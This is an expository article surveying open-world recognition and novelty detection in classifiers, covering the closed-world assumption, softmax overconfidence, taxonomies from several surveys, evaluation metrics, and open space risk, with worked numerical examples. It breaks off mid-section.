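# Open-world recognition and novelty detection: how learning systems handle inputs they were not trained on

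## Closed worlds, open worlds and the terms of the subject

Open-world recognition is the area of machine learning that studies how classifiers can handle kinds of input their training did not cover. An ordinary classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples and assigns every input to one of them. An open-world system must also flag inputs that fit none of its classes, collect them, and learn new classes from them. The flagging step, often called novelty detection, has a large literature of its own.

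Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, gives an example from stream ecology. The mix of species in a stream indicates which pollutants have been in the water, so he and his colleagues built a system to identify and count freshwater insects and other small invertebrates from photographs. Entomologists collected 100 specimens from each of 54 taxa (named biological groups, such as species or genera), and the trained classifier identified about 90% of specimens correctly. But the United States alone has about 1,200 species of freshwater insect, the world has about 76,000, and field samples also contain leaves and trash. The classifier assigns everything it is shown to one of the 54 taxa, even when none of them is correct.

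The obvious remedy is to score how familiar each specimen looks and reject any that score below a threshold. Any threshold will reject some specimens that belong to the 54 taxa and accept some that don't. Raising it reduces the second kind of error but increases the first. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal, and a simple estimate in 2011 put it at 20% for the insect classifier. In a sample of 1,000 specimens, half of them from the 54 taxa, the system would then reject 100 of the 500 that belong and accept 100 of the 500 that don't. A fifth of the specimens it accepted would therefore be ones it had no correct name for, even before counting the ordinary 10% of misidentifications. Dietterich concluded that nobody could use the classifier without first dealing with novel classes.

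Better accuracy on the listed taxa doesn't solve this problem. *AquaMonitor* (2025), a dataset of image sequences for monitoring aquatic invertebrates, reports F1-scores (a measure that combines missed and false identifications, with 1 as perfect) above 0.98 for each of its eleven most common taxa, but these scores don't cover a beetle that isn't on the list. The harm from a misidentification also varies a good deal. *Deep learning powered real-time identification of insects using citizen science data* (2023) mentions that a classifier might label a small red berry as a lady beetle, which is fairly harmless, or label an unlisted invasive species as a benign one, which is more serious.

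### The closed-world assumption

The idea that the list is complete is older than modern classifiers. Early question-answering systems in artificial intelligence proved answers from a database of facts, and their designers had to decide what a failed proof meant. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) formalized one answer as the closed-world assumption, which says that if the system cannot prove a fact, it treats the fact as false. For example, if an airline database has no entry for an Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, the system concludes that the flight does not connect those cities.

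Without the closed-world assumption, such a system can answer little. Reiter gives the example of a database with four teachers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, which records that *a* and *b* teach student *B*. Under ordinary logic, a query for the teachers who do not teach *B* returns nobody, because no record states that *c* or *d* doesn't, and a missing record proves nothing. Under the closed-world assumption, the query returns *c* and *d*, as users would expect. Listing every negative fact by hand would give the same result, but negative facts usually far outnumber positive ones.

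Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain being represented." He thought most applications could meet this requirement, and an airline, for example, does know its own flights. But the assumption can fail even inside a database. If the records state that a person is in Boston or Vancouver without specifying which, the system can prove neither, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the records.

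Reiter called the opposite convention the open-world assumption. It permits gaps in what a system knows, so a missing record doesn't show whether a fact is true or false. *Analyzing the Roles of Descriptions and Actions in Open Systems* (Hewitt and de Jong, 1983) studies large, open-ended systems that are spread over many sites and run many processes at once. Gaps are hard to avoid in such systems. If a search finds nothing, the fact may be stored somewhere the search didn't look, or someone may add it later.

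Classifiers have the closed-world assumption built in, though it usually goes unstated. The simplest case is the nearest-class-mean classifier, which averages the training examples of each class and gives a new input the label of the closest average. With four classes on a plane, the boundaries between the clusters look sensible near the training data. But the four regions together cover the whole plane, so any input gets one of the four labels, however far it is from the training examples.

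The algebra is short. Take a point at distance $r$ from the origin in the direction of a unit vector $u$, and let $\mu_k$ be the mean of class $k$. The squared distance from the point to that mean is

$$\|ru-\mu_k\|^2 = r^2 - 2r\,(u\cdot\mu_k) + \|\mu_k\|^2.$$

The term $r^2$ is the same for every class, and for large $r$ the middle term outweighs the last one. The label therefore goes to the class with the largest $u\cdot\mu_k$, that is, the class whose mean lies furthest in the direction of the point. Ties aside, this rule picks a class in every direction, however far away the point is. The gap in squared distance between the nearest and second-nearest class means grows with $r$, so by that measure a very remote point looks like an easy case. *Learning and the Unknown* (Boult, Cruz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of steps toward open-world recognition, makes the general point that unknown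 inputs need not look uncertain to a learning system. Open space risk is a measure of how much of this remote space a recognizer assigns to its known classes.

Deep networks do something similar in a space with many more dimensions. A network turns an image into a list of numbers $z_1, z_2, \dots$, its features, which serve as an internal description of the input; the network in Dietterich's account has 1,024 of them. From the features it computes a raw score for each class, the logit, as a weighted sum:

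$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{jk}\,z_j .$$

The softmax function then converts the logits into numbers that sum to one:

$$\hat p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{\sum_{k'}\exp(\ell_{k'})}.$$

People commonly read softmax outputs as probabilities. The sum in the softmax denominator covers only the training classes, so no share is left for "none of these". This is the closed-world assumption. Suppose a classifier of cats and dogs gives a photograph of a cat logits of 2.0 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Softmax turns these into 82% for cat. Now suppose a photograph of an aeroplane gets −3.0 for cat and −4.5 for dog. Both logits are much lower, but softmax depends only on the difference between them, which is still 1.5, so the aeroplane also gets 82% for cat.

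### Known classes, unknown classes and two kinds of shift

A known class has labelled training examples, and an unknown class has none. (Some papers call these "known known classes" and "unknown unknown classes".) Known unknowns are training examples labelled only as belonging to none of the classes of interest. If Dietterich's entomologists had photographed a few hundred leaves and bits of trash and labelled them "not one of the 54", those pictures would be known unknowns. They would probably help the classifier reject leaves, but they might not help it reject a mayfly from outside the 54 taxa, which looks much more like the other insects than like a leaf.

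An open world is a setting in which unforeseen kinds of input keep arriving during use. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways these inputs can differ from the training data, using the joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. In covariate shift, the inputs change while the set of labels stays the same, as with a new camera, a blurred picture, or a sketch where the training set had photographs. In semantic shift, new classes appear, which changes $P(Y)$ and also $P(X)$, because new kinds of things look different.

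*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent axes. A bicycle shown to a system that never trained on bicycles is a pure case of semantic shift, while the same bicycle in fog involves both. The two kinds of shift call for different responses. Under covariate shift, developers mostly want the classifier to give the correct label anyway, but under semantic shift none of its labels is correct. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that even within one kind of shift, the sensible response may be to clean up the input, discard it or retrain the model, so an alarm that only flags the input can leave the operator with most of the decision still to make.

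### One classifier, three inputs, five tasks

Several research communities have worked on flagging unfamiliar inputs, each with its own name for the task. The names overlap, and surveys disagree about some of the borders, but the core requirements are easy to compare using one example. Suppose a classifier trained on sharp photographs of cats and dogs is given three new pictures: an aeroplane, a badly blurred cat and a fox. The aeroplane and the fox are both semantic shift, though the fox is much harder to detect, and the blurred cat is covariate shift. The table uses Yang and colleagues' definitions.

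| Task | Aeroplane | Blurred cat | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, sensory | does not arise | anomalous | does not arise |
| Anomaly detection, semantic | anomalous | normal | anomalous |
| Novelty detection | novel | not novel | novel |
| Out-of-distribution detection | out | usually in | out |
| Open set recognition | unknown | cat | unknown |
| Open-world recognition | unknown, later "aeroplane" | cat | unknown, later "fox" |

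Anomaly detection starts from a definition of what is normal and reports departures from it. It treats everything normal as one class, so it doesn't have to tell a normal cat from a normal dog. Sensory anomaly detection looks for changes in the surface appearance of things and assumes that no new categories will appear. In factory inspection, for example, every item on the line is the same product, and some have scratches. Semantic anomaly detection looks for things of the wrong category, so if cats are normal, it should accept a blurred image of a cat.

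Novelty detection and semantic anomaly detection flag the same inputs, and Yang and colleagues say that the two share a problem definition. But people typically treat an anomaly as a fault or fraud to get rid of, and a novel input as material for later study or training. An agent that acts, unlike an image classifier, may have to judge a whole situation rather than one input.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Taken literally, this definition makes a blurred picture of a cat OOD if no training picture was blurred. Most work on image classification takes "distribution" to mean the distribution of labels, so the blurred cat is in-distribution and the classifier should label it a cat. The stricter definition is still used where mistakes can do serious harm. A hospital, for example, may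 well want its image classifier to decline any scan that differs from the training scans, even if the only difference is blur. Under either definition, the detector must not reduce the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs.

In open set recognition, a system must both classify inputs from the classes it knows and reject all others. A system trained on cats and dogs answers "cat", "dog" or "unknown". It should label both a fox and an aeroplane "unknown", and it does not have to tell them apart.

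In open-world recognition, the system then selects pictures from the unknown pile, obtains labels for them (from a person, say), and adds the new classes to its list without losing the old ones. After learning from enough foxes, it should label the next one "fox" but still label a badger "unknown", so it has to update the boundary between known and unknown each time the list grows.

### Measuring detection

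Nearly every detector in this literature scores how familiar an input looks, and the user sets the threshold. Two measures of detector performance are standard, and both can be worked out by hand on a test with 100 known and 100 unknown inputs.

FPR@95 is the percentage of unknown inputs that a system accepts as known when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs, so lower is better. FPR stands for false positive rate, and a positive here is an input accepted as known. If the threshold that accepts 95 of 100 known inputs also accepts 60 of 100 unknown ones, FPR@95 is 60%.

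AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. Pairing each known input with each unknown one gives 10,000 pairs here, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the known input has the higher familiarity score. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

In this test, an FPR@95 of 60% is compatible with an AUROC anywhere from 0.38 to about 0.96. Of the 10,000 pairs, 3,800 are certain wins, because each of the 95 accepted known inputs outscores each of the 40 rejected unknown ones. Another 360 are certain losses, because the 5 rejected known inputs lose to all 60 accepted unknown ones, and so does the lowest-scoring accepted known input, whose score sets the threshold (leaving ties aside). The other 5,840 pairs could go either way. At the top of the AUROC range, the detector ranks almost every pair correctly, and the high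 FPR@95 is due to six unusual known inputs (very blurred cats, perhaps). The threshold may reject only five of them, so it has to drop to the score of the sixth, and 60 unknown inputs score above that. FPR@95 matters to someone who has to accept 95% of known inputs in practice. For comparing scoring methods in general, AUROC has the advantage that a few unusual images affect it less.

Neither measure shows whether the system labels an accepted cat as "cat", so papers on open set recognition also report accuracy on the known classes. Some use a joint measure that counts correct classifications at a fixed rate of false acceptance.

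*Out-of-distribution detection algorithms for robust insect classification* (2023) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.72. This means that in 28% of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the detector scored the unfamiliar image as at least as familiar as the other. At the threshold its developers found most promising, both error rates were 31%. That is higher than the 20% in the 2011 study, but the two studies used different insects and different unknown inputs, and how closely the unknowns resemble the known classes can greatly affect the results.

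## How the surveys divide the problem

Researchers disagree about how to sort these tasks. Some of the disagreement is only about names. The rest is about what systems may train on and which inputs count as unknown, and those choices affect a system's scores.

The idea of flagging odd inputs is much older than open set recognition. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) trace anomaly detection to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates markedly from the rest of its sample. They point out that this definition doesn't specify how to measure deviation or how much of it counts as marked. The choice of measure matters because two photographs can be nearly the same pixel by pixel and still be far apart in a network's features. The definition also doesn't involve classes, so it only separates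 observations that fit in with the rest of the sample from those that don't.

Open set recognition also requires a system to tell the known classes apart. In *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) mention a way of evaluating it as a combination of novelty detection and multi-class recognition, but they also explain why the usual novelty detectors are a poor basis for it. Novelty detection often uses a one-class classifier, which draws a boundary around the training data and rejects whatever falls outside it. One version uses the smallest sphere that encloses the data. If developers draw a single boundary around cats and dogs together, they lose the information the labels give about how the two differ, and performance suffers. If they give each class its own boundary, the resulting system is still poor at detecting novelty. Geng and colleagues conclude that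 open set recognition needs purpose-built classifiers. A year later, Boult and colleagues judged the existing ones "genuinely insufficient" for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

Geng and colleagues also leave out classifiers with a reject option, which decline to answer when their confidence is low, typically on an input like a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. The designers of these classifiers still assume that every input belongs to a known class, so they don't test them on unknown classes such as foxes or aeroplanes. In *Managing the unknown*, Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023) treat uncertainty estimation as a neighbouring field for a similar reason. Some uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, which more training data won't remove. For open set recognition, they are interested in uncertainty that comes from a lack of training data.

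Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) define open set recognition more broadly in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*. They include systems that separate known from unknown inputs without classifying the known ones. Yang and colleagues would call such a system a novelty detector. The choice of name doesn't change the system's AUROC, but it can mislead a reader who compares that AUROC with one from a system that also had to classify the known inputs, for example as cats or dogs.

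### What a system may train on

Geng and colleagues sort classes by what the training data contain about them, extending Donald Rumsfeld's remark about "known knowns". Besides known classes, known unknowns and unknown classes, they include "unknown known" classes, for which the system has a description but no examples. A classifier with no photographs of zebras might have a list of their attributes, such as hooves, a mane and black and white stripes. Recognizing classes from such descriptions is called zero-shot learning. Geng and colleagues distinguish it from open set recognition, in which the system has no information about the unknown classes. Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels*, exclude zero-shot learning, arguing that most agents in an open world have no means of extracting the attributes.

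Many OOD detectors also train on example outliers, an extra collection of images that belong to none of the known classes, and learn to spread their softmax output evenly over the classes when they get one. A classifier of cats and dogs, for example, would be trained to output 50% cat and 50% dog for a photograph of a bridge. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues say that this conflicts with the assumptions of open set recognition. The reason, according to Yang and colleagues, is that the theory of open set recognition requires a guaranteed bound on open space risk, which discourages the use of additional data.

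Authors don't keep to this border in practice. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018), a paper from Boult's laboratory, describes a network trained in this way. Geng and colleagues list the paper under open set recognition, as do Jafarzadeh and colleagues, while Yang and colleagues list it under OOD detection. The heading determines which methods it is compared with. A detector trained on thousands of outliers has an advantage over one trained on none, particularly if the outliers resemble the unknown inputs in the test.

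The theoretical reason for the border has also weakened. Earlier definitions, including those from Jafarzadeh and colleagues' own laboratory, required a recognizer to have provably bounded open space risk. Jafarzadeh and colleagues drop this explicit condition because they think deep networks meet it anyway. They argue that pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so if a network applies a finite number of bounded operations to them, each feature does too. The features of all possible images therefore lie inside some box, and a classifier that labels everything outside the box "unknown" assigns only a finite region to its known classes.

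The proof is correct, but no image can produce features outside the box, so this classifier never rejects anything. An ordinary network for cats and dogs would satisfy the bound while labelling every aeroplane a cat or a dog. A bound this loose is no reason to trust a recognizer, and it's hard to see why anyone should give up useful training data to preserve it. Jafarzadeh and colleagues have a better argument for abandoning the bound, which is that the features of unknown inputs often overlap with those of known ones. They suggest that in deep networks this overlap is at least as big a problem as unknown inputs whose features are far from those of known ones.

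The surveys also differ in how they treat anomalies in the training data. Salehi and colleagues separate anomaly detection, where the training data may contain some anomalies, from novelty detection, where they contain none. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues go a little further and describe anomaly detection as a search for abnormal samples that may already be in the training data. This is close to what Yang and colleagues call outlier detection, in which the system gets all the data at once, with no separate test set, and treats the majority as normal. A typical use is cleaning a dataset.

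"Anomaly detection" can refer to several different tasks, and the difference can affect whether a method works. If a factory trains a detector on 10,000 photographs of its product and 50 of them show scratched items, the detector may learn to treat scratches as normal. A good result on a clean training set doesn't show that the same method would work with those 50 photographs included.

### Which inputs count as unknown

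A detector's score also depends on where the unknown inputs come from, which varies by field. In a common novelty detection test using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the system trains on one digit and must flag the other nine. In open set recognition, it typically trains on six digits and must name those six and reject the other four. In OOD detection, testers usually treat a whole dataset as known and take the unknown inputs from elsewhere. For example, they train a system on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and test whether it rejects photographs of house numbers.

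Yang and colleagues say that open set recognition and OOD detection tackle the same problem despite these traditions. That is fair as a statement about definitions, but the tests can differ greatly in difficulty. House numbers differ from cats and trucks in almost every respect, including colour and composition, so a detector might do well without using any information about the classes. By contrast, a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 1 share the same ink, background and style. Unknown inputs in open set recognition don't customarily come from another dataset, but Salehi and colleagues note that nothing in the definition forbids it.

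Geng and colleagues discuss a number for how open a test is, called its openness. If the system trains on $T$ classes and the test contains $E$ classes, their version is

$$O^* = 1-\sqrt{\frac{2T}{T+E}} .$$

When the test contains only the training classes, $E=T$ and the openness is 0. With six digits in training and ten in the test, it is 0.13. For Tiny-ImageNet, where researchers usually train on 20 classes and test on all 200, it is 0.57. An earlier formula also included the number of classes the system had to recognize, and it could give meaningless negative values. With 3 classes to recognize, 10 in training and 15 in the test, it gives about −0.05.

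The repaired formula still depends only on the number of classes, not on how similar they are. One common test splits CIFAR-10 at random into six known and four unknown classes, for an openness of 0.13, so cats may well be known and dogs unknown. Another test trains on the four kinds of vehicle and uses ten kinds of animal from a related dataset as the unknown classes. Its openness is much higher, at 0.33, but telling animals from vehicles is probably easier than telling dogs from cats. Openness is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different tests, though it can be useful when more and more unknown classes are added to the same test.

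Geng and colleagues warn against plain accuracy because it can give a high score to a system that recognizes nothing. On a test with 100 known and 900 unknown inputs, a system that always answers "unknown" scores 90% if accuracy includes correct rejections. One alternative is to average the accuracy on known inputs and the accuracy on unknown inputs, which lowers this system's score to 50%. Geng and colleagues also advise against calculating F-scores as if "unknown" were one more class, because a correct rejection would then count as a success for a class that has no training examples.

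Some earlier work recommended setting the threshold according to the openness of the problem, but openness depends on the number of unknown classes, which the tester knows but a user doesn't. In their comparison, Geng and colleagues chose thresholds using only the training classes. They treated about two-thirds of these classes as known and the rest as unknown, picked the threshold that worked best, and kept it fixed for the real test. Under this rule, several methods did well on some datasets and badly on others. W-SVM, for example, performed well on letters but much worse on handwritten digits. Tuning the threshold to the test may well hide this kind of weakness.

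### From detecting to learning

Everything so far concerns systems that stay the same while unknown inputs arrive. Jafarzadeh and colleagues were more interested in systems that change, and they compared research areas by the abilities each one requires. One ability is managing unknown inputs, which means deciding which rejected inputs to keep, which to ignore, and when there are enough to learn from. This is useful because, as Geng and colleagues point out, a system can't tell from a single rejected image whether it is an isolated oddity or the first example of a new class.

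The table shortens their comparison. "Group" means sorting unknown inputs into separate classes, such as one for foxes and another for badgers.

| Task | Classify known | Detect unknown | Manage unknown | Group unknown | Learn over many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty, anomaly and OOD detection | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Open set recognition | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Generalized novelty discovery | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
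| Class-incremental learning | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Unsupervised class-incremental learning | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Open-world recognition with labels | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Open-world learning without labels | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Jafarzadeh and colleagues treat OOD detection as a yes-or-no decision, while Yang and colleagues require the system to also classify known inputs. Yang and colleagues' definition would change the table's first "no" for OOD detection to "yes".

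Generalized novelty discovery is close to open-world learning but works on a single batch of data. For example, a system trained on cats and dogs would label those animals in a folder of pictures and sort the other animals into groups. Repeating this on each new batch and learning from the results would make the system a kind of open-world learner, but Jafarzadeh and colleagues think this would take too long on large datasets. Class-incremental learning does continue over time, but the system receives labelled examples of each new class, so it doesn't have to detect new classes itself. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses the ability to recognize old classes as it learns new ones.

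The unsupervised version needs no labels, but by their account it creates new classes too readily, adding one as soon as it encounters a novel object, even if the "object" is only noise. An open-world learner would store that image until it had enough similar ones to form a meaningful group. Barcina-Blanco and colleagues discuss much of this work under continual learning, and mention that researchers who study data streams call the arrival of new classes "concept evolution".

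Jafarzadeh and colleagues complain that the surveys by Boult and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues did not really differentiate open set and open-world learning from all these related problems. This is a little harsh on Geng and colleagues, who compare nine tasks in a table. But they compare the tasks by which classes appear in training and which in testing, and a task with many rounds of training doesn't fit that layout. They discuss open-world recognition separately, as an extension of open set recognition that still needed much more work.

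### The dispute over "open world"

Jafarzadeh and colleagues argue that operating in an open world requires learning about unknown items, not just detecting or ignoring them. They follow a 2015 definition from their own laboratory and object to papers that use the term for work that doesn't meet it. They classify *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017) as novelty detection and *Analyzing the Robustness of Open-World Machine Learning* (2019) as OOD detection. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (2019) deals with long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and most have very few. They classify it as open set recognition because it never shows how to learn a new class. They add that their own laboratory has also "fallen into the title trap" with *Automatic Open-World Reliability Assessment* (2021).

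*Open World Compositional Zero-Shot Learning* (2021) explicitly redefines "open world". Its classes are combinations of a state and an object, such as "wet cat" or "sliced apple". The system learns all the states and objects in training, and the world is open in the sense that any combination of them may turn up. "Wet dog" could be a new class, but "wet fox" could not unless "fox" was already on the list of objects. Jafarzadeh and colleagues find it unrealistic to assume that all the states and objects are available in advance. The assumption also removes the main difficulty in the insect example, which is that some species are not on the list.

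Most of the other surveys agree with Jafarzadeh and colleagues on the name of the task. Geng and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Barcina-Blanco and colleagues all describe open-world recognition or learning as detection followed by learning. Mahdavi and Carvalho instead list "open-world recognition", "open set recognition" and "open category learning" as names for responses to the same kind of failure, and use "open set recognition" themselves.

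Part of the disagreement comes from using "open world" to describe both a setting and a task. Yang and colleagues, for instance, write of deploying a model in an open-world scenario, meaning only that inputs from outside the training distribution may arrive. A fixed classifier can work in such a setting without learning from those inputs. On this reading, there is some justification for using "open world" in the title of a paper that tests a fixed classifier, but not "open-world learning".

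In the formal definitions of Jafarzadeh and colleagues, too, adding new classes doesn't quite determine whether a learner is open-world. Their "open-world representation learner" uses unknown inputs to improve its features but never adds a class. Their "open-set class incremental learner" does add classes, but they don't call it open-world, because the labels it learns from arrive whether or not it requests them. When humans provide the labels, an open-world learner in their sense must choose which inputs to request labels for.

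This last distinction has a large effect on results. In earlier open-world experiments, according to Jafarzadeh and colleagues, the experimenters supplied labels for all the unknown inputs, not just the ones the system had detected. A system that mistook half the foxes for dogs would still receive correct labels for all of them before the next round of training. Jafarzadeh and colleagues consider the resulting performance unrealistically good, since outside the laboratory nobody would know to correct the foxes that the system had classified as dogs.

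## Open space risk, and why rejecting uncertain inputs is not enough

A system that mistakes half the foxes for dogs needs a better rule for when to answer "unknown". Boult and colleagues argue that the simplest rule, answering "unknown" whenever the classifier is unsure, is not enough, and neither is adding a background class for everything else. They write that "uncertain is not unknown". This claim can be checked using open space risk, though the term needs a careful definition.

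### The definition and its denominator

In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave what they believed was the first formal definition of open set recognition. Ideally, a recognizer would minimize its expected error over all the inputs it will ever receive. Nobody knows the distribution of those inputs, so developers instead minimize the error on the training examples (the empirical risk). Scheirer and colleagues pointed out that developers also know where the training examples are. In open space, the space far from those examples, there is no good basis for labeling an input as a known class.

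Take one known class, and let $f(x)$ be 1 where the recognizer accepts an input as that class and 0 elsewhere. Let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains all the training examples of the class as well as the open space $O$. The open space risk is

$$R_O(f)=\frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}.$$

The numerator measures the accepted open space, and the denominator measures all the accepted space, both near the training data and far from it, so the risk is a fraction between 0 and 1. The definition uses a ball because Scheirer and colleagues wanted to treat all labels as equally likely throughout open space, and no probability distribution can be constant over an infinite space.

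Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the training examples of cats fill the interval from −1 to 1. A recognizer that accepts everything from −3 to 3 covers 6 units of space, 4 of them open, so its risk is 4/6, or about 0.67. Within a ball of radius $R$, a recognizer that accepts every number above 0 covers 1 unit near the data and $R-1$ units of open space. Its risk is $(R-1)/R$, which is 0.9 for a radius of 10 and approaches 1 as the ball grows.

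The denominator is easy to get wrong. Dividing by only the accepted space near the training data would give 4/2 = 2 for the interval and infinity for the half-line. This differs from the 2013 formula but ranks recognizers in the same order, since a ratio of $q$ corresponds to a fraction of $q/(1+q)$. Geng and colleagues print the 2013 formula but describe it as comparing open space with the whole space, which suggests a third version that measures accepted open space as a share of the entire ball.

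The 2013 paper shifts between two of these versions. It first describes a classifier that separates two classes with a plane and accepts everything on one side. In its example, the plane separates dogs from frogs and birds, and a raccoon falls on the dogs' side because nothing limits how far that side extends. If the training data fit in a ball of radius $r_y$ and the outer ball has radius $r_o$, the risk in $d$ dimensions is about $1-(r_y/r_o)^d$. In 100 dimensions, the risk is 0.9999 even when the outer ball is only 10% wider than the inner one.

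They then consider a slab, the space between two parallel planes, and give its risk as zero because a slab of fixed thickness takes up a vanishing share of a growing ball. But the denominator in their formula covers only the accepted space, not the whole ball. In two or more dimensions, nearly all of a slab lies far from the data once the ball is large, so the formula gives a risk that approaches 1. The table gives the limits as the ball grows.

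| Accepted region | Share of accepted space (2013 formula) | Ratio to accepted space near the data | Share of the whole ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 on a line | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| Above 0 on a line | 1 | infinite | 0.5 |
| Slab, two or more dimensions | 1 | infinite | 0 |

The formula seems a better guide than the zero, because a slab extends to infinity. Geng and colleagues also note that slab models leave the space of each known class unbounded. Scheirer and colleagues call their formula only one theoretical possibility, and since computing it may be intractable, their method minimizes a substitute.

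Low open space risk is easy to achieve alone, for example by accepting only a tiny region around one training cat. The full problem therefore adds the empirical risk $R_E$:

$$\arg\min_f\;\{R_O(f)+\lambda_r R_E(f)\}.$$

The constant $\lambda_r$ sets how much training errors count. Suppose $R_E$ is the share of training cats the recognizer rejects, and the cats are spread evenly from −1 to 1. Accepting only −0.5 to 0.5 gives an open space risk of 0 and an empirical risk of 0.5. Accepting −3 to 3 gives an open space risk of 0.67 and an empirical risk of 0. The narrow recognizer has the lower total when $\lambda_r=1$ (0.5 versus 0.67), and the wide one does when $\lambda_r=2$ (0.67 versus 1). Accepting exactly −1 to 1 beats both because both risks are zero, but this recognizer would reject a new cat at 1.05, which the objective doesn't penalize because no training cat was at that position.

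Rejecting inputs can only lower the score on a test without unknown classes, so such a test would make rejection look pointless. Scheirer and colleagues therefore require tests of open set recognition to include classes that were absent from training.

The definition also does not specify how much space counts as near the data. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) draws a ball of radius $r$ around every training example and treats everything outside these balls as open. Suppose the training cats sit at −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9. With $r=0.1$, the balls cover −1 to 1, and accepting −3 to 3 has a risk of 0.67, as before. With $r=1$, they cover −1.9 to 1.9 and the risk of the same recognizer drops to 0.37, so a risk figure means little without the radius.

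### Scores that fall off with distance

One way to control the risk is to use a score that drops in every direction as an input moves away from the training examples. Scheirer, Jain and Boult (2014), in *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition*, called such models compact abating probability models. "Abating" refers to the falling score. "Compact" is used in its mathematical sense and means roughly that the accepted region has a definite edge and doesn't extend to infinity.

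For the cats between −1 and 1, a simple abating score is $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the distance from an input to that interval. A threshold of 0.1 accepts everything within 2.3 units of the interval, which gives an open space risk of 0.70. Raising the threshold to 0.5 reduces that distance to 0.69 units and the risk to 0.41. The risk goes to zero as the threshold approaches 1, so a developer can choose a level of risk and find a threshold that meets it.

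Keeping the accepted region bounded requires both the threshold and the score's decay toward zero. The score $e^{-t}$ is positive everywhere, so without a threshold, a system that picks the highest-scoring class would label every input. If a score levelled off at 0.2 instead, every point on the line would pass a threshold of 0.1.

Bendale and Boult proved that the guarantee still holds when a system combines several abating scores in a sum with non-negative weights, because joining a finite number of bounded regions gives another bounded region. A class with several clusters, such as cats seen from the front and cats seen from the side, can therefore have one score per cluster.

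Bendale and Boult also extended the result to linear transformations of the features, but it weakens when the transformation discards dimensions. For example, if an input consists of an object's width and height and the model keeps only the width, it will accept any object of the right width, however tall. They acknowledge that if some risk remains in the reduced space, the risk in the original space may grow exponentially with the number of missing dimensions. A deep network's mapping from pixels to features isn't linear, so their theorem doesn't show that limiting the risk in feature space also limits it in image space.

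They also warn that at the threshold with zero risk "there may be minimal or no generalization ability". The recognizer might accept only near-copies of its training examples.

### Confidence that grows with distance

Rejecting uncertain inputs looks similar, because it also thresholds a score. The classic version is C. K. Chow's rule, in which a wrong label has a loss of 1 and declining to answer has a smaller loss $d$. If the most probable class has probability $p$, labelling the input has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the rule declines when $1-p$ is greater than $d$. With $d=0.2$, it declines when the top probability is below 80%. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule has a lower expected loss.

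But the probabilities can only be correct if the list of classes is complete. Suppose cats and dogs differ in a single feature $x$, are equally common, and follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1, cats around −1 and dogs around 1. Then

$$P(\text{dog}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

This is 50% at $x=0$, 88% at the average dog ($x=1$), and 99.995% at $x=5$. Dogs are about 3,000 times rarer at $x=5$ than at $x=1$, and the probability is so high there only because cats are even rarer. It is correct if the animal must be a cat or a dog, but it doesn't measure whether the animal is either.

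With $d=0.2$, Chow's rule rejects inputs between −0.69 and 0.69 and accepts everything else, so its open space risk approaches 1. A stricter threshold doesn't help. At 99%, the rule rejects inputs between −2.3 and 2.3, including about 90% of real cats and dogs, but still accepts an input at 5 or 5,000.

Chow's rule does suit ambiguous inputs, such as an animal at $x=0$, which reject options are meant to handle. A linear support vector machine separates two classes with a plane that leaves the widest possible gap between them. Bendale and Boult say that rejecting inputs close to this plane doesn't manage open space risk either. Both rules reject only inputs near a boundary between classes, so they accept an input far from the boundary even if it is also far from all the training examples.

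Softmax thresholds in a deep network have the same problem. Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so doubling every feature doubles the gaps between logits. The cat photograph with logits of 2.0 and 0.5 got 82% for cat. Doubling its features would raise that to 95%, and multiplying them by five would raise it to 99.9%. Rudd, Scheirer and colleagues (2015) also warn of high-confidence errors far from the training data.

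Real photographs may rarely produce such extreme features, but softmax can fail without them. The aeroplane with logits of −3.0 and −4.5 got exactly the same 82% as the cat, so no threshold can accept one and reject the other. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) points to artificial images that networks assign with high confidence to a class no person would choose. The paper argues that a softmax threshold helps somewhat but doesn't solve the problem.

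### Extra constants, background classes and uncertainty estimates

Matan and colleagues suggested adding a constant to the softmax denominator:

$$\hat p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\ell_k)}{C+\sum_{k'}\exp(\ell_{k'})}.$$

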